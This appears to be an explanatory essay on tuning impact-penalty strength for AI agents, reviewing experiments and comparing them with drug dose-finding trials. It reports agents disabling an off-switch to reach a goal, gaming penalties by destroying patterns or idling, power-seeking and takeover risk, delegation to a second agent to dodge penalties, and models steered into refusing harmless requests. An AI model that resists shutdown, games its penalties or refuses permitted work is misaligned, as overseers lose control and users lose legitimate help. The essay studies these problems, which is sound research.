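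The impacts also have to be measured in real units. In an exercise by TurnTrout, a team has proved that its range is wide and plans to start at λ = 1, then lower it modestly until the results are good. The plan is flawed because a wide range could lie anywhere, and λ = 1 may already be below it. TurnTrout proposes tying the starting value to the impact of something small and familiar, such as making one paperclip. A designer still has to estimate how much worse a catastrophe is than that, and TurnTrout accepts that this estimate will be informal.

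### Are catastrophes really ten times bigger?

Turner conjectured that AIs with badly chosen goals cause catastrophes mainly by seeking power, since power helps with almost any goal, and gave this a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, a penalty on gaining power should be far larger for a takeover than for ordinary work. Turner concluded that steadily lowering λ avoids catastrophe if catastrophes require, for example, ten times as much power as reasonable behavior, though the factor of ten was not measured.

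Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the premise in an argument Turner quotes in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. Christiano expects people to want AI systems that negotiate agreements, reform institutions and manage the effects of other AI systems in a quickly changing world. Those are large changes, and it isn't clear that a terrible outcome would involve more impact than the intended one. Christiano also thinks the world is more likely to go wrong gradually, over months or years, than in one dramatic event. If Christiano is right, I_c / I_r would be close to 1 and the working range would be narrow or empty.

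This objection is strong for AIs with a broad role in running the world and much weaker for a robot that moves boxes. Christiano accepts that low impact would be the right aim if people had AI capable of transforming the world, had all agreed not to use it that way, and mainly feared doing so by accident. But Christiano considers that situation unlikely. Turner's own list includes the related problem that the first developer to set the penalty too low, or drop it, could cause the catastrophe that everyone else was avoiding.

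Some tasks have a large impact even when they go well. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid from Earth. A low-impact AI would refuse, because saving the Earth is itself a large impact. They propose exempting the wanted effect from the penalty. Two AIs each calculate one of the two coordinates for aiming the laser, and each considers only the case in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so each AI can supply a correct coordinate without expecting much impact. When both are on, the laser has both coordinates and deflects the asteroid.

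An exemption of this kind lowers the measured impact of the reasonable plan but not of most catastrophes, which widens the working range. But if Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other working, their behavior would become unpredictable. In a simpler version, the designer exempts the content of a message the AI sends, but then the penalty does not protect against a dangerous message.

The factor of ten must also hold for impact as the penalty measures it. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that predicts its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the penalty measures how much mass moves, killing everyone is trivial by comparison, so the catastrophe has less measured impact than the reasonable plan. They also discuss penalties on gains in an agent's own abilities, which the agent can avoid by building a second agent that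 gains the power instead. In the three-plan example, if such a trick cut the catastrophe's measured impact from 10 to 1.5, the working range would vanish even though the catastrophe would be just as bad.

A designer who is right about all of this in one situation may still be wrong in another. *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* makes this point about other ways of limiting an AI, such as having it choose at random from its better options. In one possible world, results collapse if the designer goes slightly past the best setting. In another, a wide range of settings works, but that range excludes the one needed in the first world, so no single setting is good in both.

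The same can happen with λ. Suppose the utilities are the same as before, but the reasonable plan has an impact of 1 and the catastrophe 10 in one setting, and 0.1 and 0.5 in another. The working range is 0.044 to 0.6 in the first setting and 1 to 6 in the second, so no single λ works in both. At λ = 0.8, the agent does nothing in the first setting and causes the catastrophe in the second.

### When a cap works and no coefficient does

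In the example with an empty range, the catastrophe had an impact of 1.5 and no λ led the agent to choose the reasonable plan, but a cap on impact can. If the designer forbids any plan with an impact above 1.2, this rules out the catastrophe, and the agent prefers the reasonable plan's utility of 0.6 to the zero it would get for doing nothing. A cap and a penalty therefore lead to different behavior here, although they led to the same behavior for the robot with the vase.

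A graph with impact on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis shows why. Each plan is a point, and the frontier consists of the plans that no other plan beats by offering more utility for the same impact or less. Plans with equal scores at a given λ lie on a straight line with slope λ, so the agent chooses the plan that such a line touches first as it moves down from above. If a plan sits in a dent in the frontier, the line always touches another plan first, so the agent won't choose it at any λ. In the example, a line from doing nothing to the catastrophe passes through a utility of 0.67 at an impact of 1, and the reasonable plan lies below it at 0.6. TurnTrout proved that any plan an agent would choose at some λ is also one it would choose under some cap, but the reverse isn't true.

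*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a case in which every compromise lies in a dent. A system chooses a number x between 0 and π/2. Its task loss is cos x and its harm is sin x, and it minimizes the loss plus λ times the harm. When λ is below 1, it chooses x = π/2, where the loss is 0 and the harm is at its maximum of 1. When λ is above 1, it chooses x = 0, where the loss is 1 and the harm is 0. The two choices tie when λ is exactly 1, and no λ produces a compromise. Capping the harm at 0.5 does produce one, with a loss of about 0.87.

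Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found the same effect in a game where a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures lie farther away and each move loses a point, so the ten treasures represent ten trade-offs between value and time. Agents trained with 11 different weightings of value and time found only the nearest and farthest treasures. The game was a hard test because its whole frontier is a dent. In a second game, whose frontier is unknown, fixed weightings found more trade-offs than a method designed to find those in dents. The harm from using a coefficient therefore depends on the task.

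Sometimes the best behavior under a cap or a quota is a random mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. The agent can do this by choosing at random between its two permitted moves at every step, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns to.

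A cap meant to prevent catastrophes, however, has to apply to every plan separately, not to the average impact of a mixture of plans. If only average impact is capped, at 1, an agent could cause the catastrophe, with its impact of 1.5, two times out of three and otherwise do nothing. Its average impact would be 1 and its average utility 0.67, which is better than the 0.6 it would get from the reasonable plan.

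Even when both methods work, one may leave more room for error than the other. With u_r = 0.6, I_r = 1 and u_c = 1, as before, they compare as follows:

| Impact of the catastrophe | Working range of λ | Range ratio | Caps that work | Ratio of caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | none | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.044 to 0.6 | 13.5 | 1 to 10 | 10 |
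| 100 | 0.004 to 0.6 | 148.5 | 1 to 100 | 100 |

The cap has the wider range when the catastrophe has less than three times the impact of the reasonable plan, and the coefficient has the wider range above that. TurnTrout prefers a coefficient partly because it tends to put more distance between reasonable plans and catastrophes. But this advantage depends on the reasonable plan's utility, and the cap always has the wider range when that utility is at most half the catastrophe's.

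A capped agent also has no reason to keep its impact below the cap. Suppose the cap is 9 and the agent finds a wasteful plan with an impact of 9 and a utility of 0.61. It will choose that plan over the reasonable one for an extra 0.01 of utility. At λ = 0.1, the wasteful plan scores −0.29 and the reasonable plan 0.5, so an agent with a penalty would choose the reasonable plan.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a more theoretical argument for a coefficient. It considers an assistant that doesn't know its true goal until a human reveals it. If the human is equally likely to reveal it at every step, the assistant does best by trading off the reward it expects now against its ability to achieve a range of goals later. The coefficient λ then roughly reflects how soon the human is likely to reveal the goal, since keeping options open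 matters more when that is soon.

Ramirez and colleagues favor caps for non-negotiable requirements. A cap sets a level that other people can check, and raising it is a visible decision. Lowering λ also relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning. Finding a λ that produces the desired level can also take many attempts. In one of their examples, it took seven complete training runs to find a λ that removed at least half of a neural network's parameters.

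Designers usually can't tell beforehand whether the plan they want lies in a dent. Ramirez and colleagues point out that they would need to know the shape of the frontier near the wanted level, which means solving the capped problem first. If an agent goes straight from doing nothing to doing harm as λ falls, the last step may have been too large, or there may be no λ that is both safe and useful. If the harm is as minor as a broken vase, the designer can go back and try smaller steps.

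## What happens to agents as the penalty is raised?

Usually, the only way to find out how an agent responds to different values of λ is to try several. The fullest measurements so far date from 2019 and 2020, when researchers trained small neural networks to play simple games under impact penalties of different strengths. Those agents were much weaker than today's, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current system would do. The results are still useful as dose-response data, because agents of the same kind attempted the same task at several penalty strengths.

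### A game with fragile patterns

SafeLife is a game that Wainwright and Eckersley built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbors dies, and all other cells stay as they are. Some patterns are stable, but removing a single cell can make them collapse or spread.

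The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove a living cell beside it. In "append" tasks, it earns three points for each cell it brings to life on marked squares. In "prune" tasks, it earns one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns often lie close by, and destroying them doesn't affect the reward, so a careless agent destroys them along the way. "Still" boards contain only stable patterns. "Spawn" boards also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

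Wainwright and Eckersley used a simple impact penalty. The agent loses λ points for every cell that differs from the starting board, and gets them back if it restores the cell. Cells that belong to its task don't count. For the final test, they instead compared the board after the agent acted with the board as it would have been without the agent, so an agent couldn't pass just by learning to satisfy the penalty.

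Each agent played 100 test levels ten times. In the table, the first number in each pair is performance, the share of the task that the agent completed. The second is the damage to green patterns, as a share of the maximum possible.

| λ | append-still | prune-still | append-spawn | prune-spawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.23 |
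| 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.10 | not tested | not tested |

In append-still, λ = 0.5 had almost no effect. Raising λ to 1.0 cut side effects by 40% compared with no penalty, and the agent did about an eighth less work. Raising λ to 1.5 cut both side effects and work by 38% from their levels at 1.0. The agent caused 0.73 units of side effects per unit of work without a penalty, and 0.50 at both λ = 1.0 and λ = 1.5. The increase from 1.0 to 1.5 therefore reduced the agent's activity without making it more careful.

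In append-spawn, raising the penalty never made the agent more careful. Harm per unit of work was 0.56 at both λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, and rose to 0.79 at λ = 1.0.

The columns differ partly because the tasks award different points. At λ = 1, the penalty for destroying a green cell equals the reward for removing a red cell, but is only a third of the reward for creating a cell. An append task should therefore need a higher λ than a prune task before the agent starts protecting green patterns. Consistent with this, λ = 0.5 reduced harm on the still boards by 22% in the prune task but by only 6% in the append task.

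By the same reasoning, the append agent should have kept working at higher values of λ, but it did not. At λ = 1.5, it used nearly all of its 1,000 steps and completed about a quarter of the task. An agent that learns by trial and error may fail to find the plan with the best score, and a strong penalty can make the search harder. Wainwright and Eckersley note that an agent can reach the time limit on a level because it is too conservative or too inept.

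On the still boards, each row describes a single trained agent, so small differences, such as the slight recovery in prune-still between λ = 1.5 and λ = 2.0, could be due to chance.

### Harm that the penalty created

On boards with spawners, agents with a moderate penalty caused damage that agents without a penalty did not. In prune-spawn, side effects on yellow patterns rose from 0.09 at λ = 0, about the level that random change alone produces, to 0.91 at λ = 0.5.

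This happened because the penalty used the starting board as its baseline. Every new cell from a spawner made the board less like the starting one, so the agent lost points for changes it had not made. It could regain those points by destroying the new cells. Wainwright and Eckersley add that such an agent would rather destroy a spawner than let it create new patterns. The agent that took sushi off a conveyor belt before the customer could eat it had the same incentive.

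The penalty also discouraged agents from leaving a level. Reaching the exit starts a new one, where spawners soon change the board and the losses begin again. In prune-spawn, the average time on a level rose from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000, even though the agent at λ = 0.5 completed nearly as much of the task as before.

Yellow side effects were still 0.87 at λ = 1.0. They fell to 0.11 at λ = 1.5, where the agent did almost no work. If a designer started at λ = 1.5 and gradually lowered it, the agent would at first do almost no work and little damage, but by λ = 1.0 it would do a little work and wreck most of the yellow patterns. This resembles the missing safe zone that Armstrong and Levinstein feared in a powerful AI, although here the agent was weak and the problem was a crude penalty.

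The result was even worse on SafeLife's navigation task, where the agent only has to reach the exit. Fragile green patterns and yellow patterns that grow back are in its way, and a careful agent would walk through the yellow ones.

| λ | Reached the exit | Green side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

A penalty of only 0.1 stopped nearly all of the work without preventing any of the harm. The small rise in side effects may not be real, since results varied widely from level to level. The agent may also be partly responsible for the failure, because it had no memory and easily walked in circles even without a penalty. But the penalty probably gave it little information about which moves did damage, because both kinds of pattern keep changing whether or not the agent touches them.

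### The working range of each task

To compare the five tasks, suppose a designer requires performance of at least 0.40 and allows side effects of at most 0.25 on both green and yellow patterns. For navigation, performance means the share of attempts that reach the exit.

| Task | Tested values of λ that qualify | Reason the others fail |
|---|---|---|
| prune-still | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | Too much harm at 0 |
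| append-still | 1.0 | Too much harm below, too little work above |
| append-spawn | none | Too much harm at 0, too little work from 0.5 up |
| prune-spawn | none | Too much harm up to 1.0, too little work at 1.0 and above |
| navigation | none | Too much harm at every setting |

The working range for prune-still extends from at most 0.5 to at least 2.0, a range ratio of 4 or more. It may be wider, because Wainwright and Eckersley tested nothing between 0 and 0.5 or above 2.0. For append-still, linear interpolation between the tested points gives limits of about 0.83 and 1.06, a ratio of only 1.3. A designer who started at λ = 3 and kept halving it would go from 1.5 to 0.75 and miss this range.

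Small changes to the two requirements change which settings in the table are acceptable. In append-spawn, λ = 0.5 misses the performance floor by 0.01, so a floor of 0.35 would give that task a working range. If the designer counted only green patterns, λ = 0.5 would qualify in prune-spawn, although the agent had disrupted nearly all the yellow ones. If the harm limit were 0.15, only prune-still would have an acceptable setting.

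The averages also don't show how bad individual games were. In append-still at λ = 1.0, the standard deviation of green side effects was 0.21, as large as the average. Since side effects can't be negative, the agent must have done at least twice the average damage in some games. A designer who needs every game to stay under the limit would need a stronger penalty than the table suggests, and possibly no penalty would be strong enough.

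### AUP in five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in 2019 in five small grid worlds, each with one possible side effect. In three of them, an agent without a penalty causes harm on its way to a goal square by getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, or disabling its own off-switch. The other two test for faults in the penalty, since an agent without one behaves well in them. A badly designed penalty might lead the agent to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or to block a pallet on its way to a person.

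The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal or rescuing the vase. If it caused the side effect, Turner and colleagues subtracted 2 points from its final score, a deduction hidden from the agent. By default, they used λ = 0.67 and 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, though five were enough in the crate world.

At the default setting, an agent that could predict the results of its moves achieved the best outcome in all five worlds. A model-free agent, which learns only by trial and error, did so in four and failed in the one with the off-switch. When Turner and colleagues varied λ for the model-free agent in the crate world, side effects returned at small values. Above λ = 1, the agent never reached a goal square in any world that had one.

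This is the cutoff described earlier, and it follows from the AUP formula. Let s be the agent's position just before the goal, and let a be the move onto it. Every Qᵢ(s, a) is 0 because the game ends there, and the auxiliary rewards are never negative, so:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = SCALE(s)

AUP reward = 1 − λ × SCALE(s) / SCALE(s) = 1 − λ

At λ = 0.67, finishing is worth 0.33 and doing nothing is worth zero, so the agent does better to finish. Above λ = 1, finishing is worth less than doing nothing. The auxiliary goals cancel out, so this cutoff is the same whichever ones the designer picks. Penalties for moves on the way to the goal can only lower the cutoff.

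The cutoff depends little on damage, because reaching the goal square breaks nothing. An agent that moved on to other work after finishing a task would probably face a much smaller penalty for finishing.

In the off-switch world, the agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch. It can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, but the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and be shut down. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

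Turner and colleagues explain the failure with a single auxiliary goal that pays 1 point for every step the agent stays on. At their default setting, each point is worth 0.4% less than the one before, so staying on forever is worth 250. An agent that disables the switch now can collect all 250. In the model-free calculation, an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch one step later and collect 249. The penalty is therefore 1, although it would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with being shut down.

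At λ = 0.67, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.003, and the agent gains 0.33 by reaching the goal afterward, so it disables the switch. Above λ = 1, the goal is no longer worth reaching. The agent then gains nothing by staying on, and even a tiny penalty is enough to keep it from disabling the switch. In this world, the agent was safe only at settings that would have made it useless in the others.

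No single λ suited the model-free agent in every world, because it needed a value below 1 to reach any goal and a value above 1 to accept shutdown. The planning agent worked in every world at λ = 0.67 because it compared two futures in which it stays passive after the first move. This comparison measured the impact correctly, which brought the minimum λ for the off-switch world below the maximum λ for the rest.

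### AUP in SafeLife

SafeLife has billions of possible boards, too many for the learning method that worked in the small worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) replaced the 30 auxiliary goals with one. They let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress each view of the board into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They also dropped the scale term, so their values of λ aren't comparable with 0.67, and the cutoff at λ = 1 no longer follows from the formula.

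Experiments on append-still-easy, a version of append-still with fewer green patterns, compared four penalty strengths (λ). At λ = 0.1, the default, agents earned 98% as much reward as agents without a penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. Agents at λ = 0.5 were more cautious. As λ rose further toward 5, the highest setting, agents stopped moving entirely.

These results identify one good penalty strength but leave the working range uncertain. The lowest strength tested, 0.1, was also the best, so the lower limit could be far below it. The upper limit is above 0.1, and exactly where depends on how much lost reward the designer accepts.

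Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on append-still-easy and then used λ = 0.1 on three other tasks as well. The table compares AUP with the same kind of agent without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Higher | 28% |
| prune-still-easy | About the same | About 75% |
| append-still | Lower | 63% |
| append-spawn | 111% | 39% |

Side effects on append-still-easy were 28% here and just over half in the test of four strengths, although the task and the default setting were the same. Turner and colleagues generated the levels at random, and their data suggest that results depended considerably on which levels an agent got. They also tested each agent on its training levels, usually only eight, and side effects tended to increase when they used more. Wainwright and Eckersley's test was harder in this respect because it used a fixed set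 of levels separate from the training levels.

On append-spawn, Wainwright and Eckersley's penalty had no working range under the limits above, and agents that Turner and colleagues trained with a similar penalty usually earned no reward. AUP agents earned more reward on the same task than agents without a penalty and did less than half as much damage. Changing how the penalty measured impact improved results more than any change in λ had.

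The extra reward was unexpected. Wainwright and Eckersley had concluded from their own results that safety reduces performance. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of perfect agents but isn't always true of agents that are still learning. They suggest the penalty may have worked as a hint during training, which would also explain why some AUP agents learned faster. If so, performance can rise at low penalties before it falls at high ones.

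In both SafeLife studies, the researchers increased λ gradually during training. Turner and colleagues started at 0.001 and raised it steadily to its final value. An agent that faces a large λ too early hasn't yet learned to earn rewards without side effects, so the quickest way for it to escape the penalty is to do nothing. Of two agents with the same final λ, one could therefore work while the other stays idle, depending on how quickly λ rose.

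### Penalties on language-model agents

Many current agents run on language models, but no published study appears to have trained such an agent under an impact penalty at several values of λ and reported both how much work it did and how much harm it caused. The therapy chatbot and the small language model described earlier had safety penalties of several strengths, but they only wrote text.

The closest results compare training with and without a penalty. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model to carry out command-line tasks and penalized destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories or dropping a database. The penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The agent had not just become passive, since it issued about 13 productive commands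 per attempt with the penalty and 4 without it.

The success rate started so low that it had little room to fall, and Li and Shi acknowledge that the result needs confirming on a more capable model. Their penalty also applied only to listed actions, which is easier than penalizing change in general.

Li and Shi also tried a penalty with no task reward. Success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid a penalty. Removing the reward is like making λ infinite, so their results cover zero penalty, one moderate penalty and an infinite one. They tested nothing in between, so the results don't show where the upper limit lies.

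*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a different kind of strength setting, tested on agents that play text adventures in which annotators had labeled choices for harms such as killing and deception. Unlike general-purpose language models, each agent had learned a single game by reinforcement learning, with a small language model to encode the text. After training, the researchers mixed the agent's preferences with those of a classifier that predicts which choices are harmful. At a strength of 0 the agent is unchanged, and at 1 the classifier makes every choice.

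| Agent | Game points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 0 | 29.7 | 162 |
| Strength 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Strength 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 |

With the penalty at half strength, the agent lost nearly half of its points and caused as many violations as random play. Raising the penalty to full strength removed a quarter of the remaining points and reduced violations by only 5%. By then the agent scored no better than one that chose at random.

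These totals make full strength look worse than it was, because the classifier targeted one type of harm at a time. The score for killing fell from 162 to 101 at half strength and to 50 at full strength. A designer who cared mainly about killing might accept the loss of points, but one who cared about all violations equally would gain almost nothing.

The last row describes an older design that subtracts λ from the value of any choice a classifier labels harmful. This agent kept 93% of the original points and committed only slightly more violations than the half-strength agent. On total violations, this is a much better tradeoff than either setting Mujtaba and colleagues tabulate, though their method lets a designer change the strength without retraining the agent.

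### Steering and over-caution

Steering is another way to adjust a trained model. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and add some multiple of it while the model runs. A small multiple steers the model weakly and has little effect, but a large one makes it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

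*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on five language models with access to tools, including ones for wire transfers and patient records. Without steering, the models made unsafe tool calls for 11% to 54% of harmful requests. Steering almost eliminated these calls, but only at strengths that also stopped the models from using tools for harmless requests or degraded their output. With a harm limit near zero, steering therefore had no working range. A looser limit might allow one, but the study measured whether models used tools for harmless requests, which is a weaker measure of work than whether they completed the task.

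Gupta and colleagues also show why a low violation rate can mislead. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, with unsafe calls on 11% of harmful requests, but it used a tool on only 11% of them, so every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. Like the SafeLife agents at high λ, it caused less harm partly because it was less active.

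*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) plots how often chat models refuse harmful and harmless requests against steering strength. Both refusal rates rise with strength, and the gap between them shows how selective the steering is. Different steering directions have nearly identical effects at high strength, where refusal is close to its maximum. Their effects differ at moderate strength, so a test at a single high strength would miss those differences.

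More selective methods can prevent harm with less loss of ability. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a form of steering that leaves the model's internal activity on harmless prompts almost unchanged. Chat models steered this way kept their general abilities as they blocked more attacks, while other steering methods gave less stable results.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in agents in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. When they forced a web agent to begin each response with "I can't", the share of harmful tasks it carried out fell from 76.2% to zero, but its success on harmless tasks also fell, from 22.4% to 10.3%. The same opening worked less well on a coding agent. The share of harmful tasks it carried out fell from 63.4% to 48.1%, and its success on harmless tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%. Hahm and colleagues then used an automated search to look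 for openings that would stop harmful tasks without affecting harmless ones. These openings raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3% for web agents and 44.6% for coding agents, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only 1.8%.

Feedback may be another way to avoid over-caution. *The Helpful Agent Problem* reports that automatic feedback about downstream errors, unlike the paper's penalty, could help agents keep granting favors but choose safer ways to do so.

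Models differ, as patients do, so the same safeguard can also have opposite effects on different models. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defenses against misuse on six chat models. One defense, PriorityGoal, cut the share of unsafe requests that DeepSeek's model accepted from 18.1% to 7.5%, but raised it from 7.5% to 25.6% on a Llama model. With another, Self-Defend, most models accepted almost no unsafe requests, but Gemma could also refuse more than half of a set of harmless requests that contained sensitive words.

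Steering strength, like λ, has no natural unit, because models differ in the size of their internal activity. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose giving agents adjustable "sliders" for traits such as how persistently they pursue a goal, scaled so that one unit shifts a standard measurement of the trait by one standard deviation. A given setting would then mean roughly the same thing in different models. They have not yet tested the sliders on working agents, so it is unknown how much useful work an agent would lose at each setting.

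## How do drug trials find a dose?

Drug developers also find a workable dose by trying several, but they have to test on people. In a phase I trial, the first stage of human testing, doctors give a few participants a dose that should do no harm, watch for adverse effects, and raise the dose in steps. Most new drugs go to healthy volunteers first, but many cancer drugs go straight to patients because they are unavoidably toxic and would not benefit a healthy person.

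### The first human dose

The starting dose usually comes from animal data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out a standard calculation in *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005). For each species they test, researchers find the highest dose that causes no significant increase in adverse effects, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL).

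Researchers then convert each NOAEL to a human dose. The FDA scales by body surface area instead of weight, which gives people less drug per kilogram than small animals. Researchers divide the dose per kilogram by 12.3 for mice, 6.2 for rats, 3.1 for most monkeys and 1.8 for dogs. They take the lowest result, unless another species is a better guide to how humans will react, and divide it by a safety factor, normally 10.

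*Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b* gives an example. The NOAEL was 50 mg/kg a day in rats and 125 mg/kg in monkeys, equivalent to 8.1 and 40.3 mg/kg in humans. The researchers divided the lower human equivalent by 10 to get 0.8 mg/kg, or about 50 mg for a person weighing 60 kg.

The factor of 10 is a convention that allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, for differences in how species absorb and break down a drug, and for adverse effects that animals can't report, such as headaches. The FDA recommends a larger factor, chosen by judgment, if toxicity rises steeply with dose, if the damage is irreversible or comes without warning, or if the drug acts on a target that nobody has tested in people.

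Scaling by surface area also adds some caution. For one set of cancer drugs, a different formula predicted the highest tolerable human dose more accurately, but it would have nearly doubled starting doses calculated from mice. The FDA kept surface-area scaling, which gives the lower dose.

Dividing an animal dose by a safety factor of 10 can't be relied on to protect people when a drug harms them in a way that it doesn't harm animals. *Beyond Body Weight* describes a 1993 trial of fialuridine, an antiviral drug, in which five patients died and two needed liver transplants. Studies in several animal species had shown no sign of this damage, which depends on a transport protein specific to humans.

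### The TGN1412 trial

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate T cells, which are white blood cells that help direct the immune system. Two others received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the six men all had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. All survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

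The dose had looked cautious. At 0.1 mg/kg, it was 500 times lower than the NOAEL in monkeys, according to *Beyond Body Weight*. The FDA's default calculation scales large proteins such as antibodies by weight and then divides by a safety factor of 10, so a monkey NOAEL of 50 mg/kg would give a starting dose of 5 mg/kg, 50 times what the men received. A larger safety factor for a new kind of drug would have lowered this figure, but only a factor far above 500 would have brought it well below 0.1 mg/kg.

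The monkeys were a poor guide because the drug's target is distributed differently on human T cells. Even so, the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, the signaling proteins that later flooded the men's blood. According to *TGN1412*, the developers could have acted on that warning and could have looked for another by doing more tests on human cells.

The timing made the outcome worse. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) says that infusions began at 8:00 and continued every ten minutes until 9:10, and that the last man to get the drug received it at 9:00. The headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Even if the first man was the quickest to react, three others had already had the drug when his headache started, and a fifth was due to receive it. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the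 ethics committee had questioned the ten-minute interval.

An expert group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, reviewed the trial for the British government. The group recommended giving the first dose of this type of drug to one person and waiting long enough for any reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

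This precaution is now standard in Europe. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which revised rules from 2007, extends it to each new dose. One person receives the drug, sometimes alongside one who receives a placebo, and doctors review the results before they treat the rest of the group. In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing stops if one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe reactions that it may have caused.

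Waiting after the first man's dose would probably have spared the other five, because everyone who took TGN1412 reacted within hours. Waiting gives less protection against adverse effects that are rare or slow. If a dose harms 20% of people, there is an 80% chance that the first volunteer will be unharmed and the others will then receive the same dose.

The guideline also changed how developers choose the starting dose. They now estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, partly from tests on human cells. Depending on how uncertain they are about a drug, they base the starting dose on this estimate, on the expected active dose or on the NOAEL. For healthy volunteers, the starting dose should normally be below the expected active dose.

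*Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports results from both approaches for a cancer drug that directs T cells against tumors. The minimal-effect estimate was 4.9 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram, and the NOAEL calculation gave 3.2. The researchers chose a starting dose of 3 nanograms per kilogram.

The European Medicines Agency notes that a starting dose far below the one expected to have an effect may be inappropriate for some patients. Someone with advanced cancer, for example, may not have time to wait for a useful dose.

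### The 3+3 rule

Cancer trials have traditionally looked for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose that keeps the rate of dose-limiting toxicity at or below a chosen target. The target is usually 20% to 33%, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. Researchers define dose-limiting toxicity separately for each trial, but *AplusB* notes that it often means an adverse effect of grade 3 (severe) or higher on a standard scale.

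Researchers also fix the list of doses in advance. The percentage increase typically gets smaller with each step, a pattern that *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* calls a modified Fibonacci sequence. A common version raises the dose by 100%, then 67%, 50%, 40% and 33%. Starting from 10 mg, this gives 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg.

The most common method for moving through the list is the 3+3 rule:

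1. Treat three patients at the current dose.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, move up to the next dose.
3. If one of them does, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up if none of the three new patients has a dose-limiting toxicity, and stop otherwise.
4. If two or three of the first three patients have one, stop.

When the trial stops, the dose below the last one tested becomes the maximum tolerated dose. In some versions, researchers first make sure that at least six patients have taken that dose. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces the rule to a 1972 clinical pharmacology course in Brussels. In the version it describes, patients join at least seven days apart, and only toxicity in the first cycle of treatment counts.

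Suppose a dose causes dose-limiting toxicity in a fraction p of patients. The trial can pass this dose in two ways. All three of the first patients may escape, which has probability (1 − p)³. Or exactly one of the first three may have a toxicity, with probability 3p(1 − p)², and the next three may all escape, with probability (1 − p)³. Multiplying the last two terms and adding the first gives:

chance of passing = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

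| True rate of dose-limiting toxicity | Chance that the trial moves up |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
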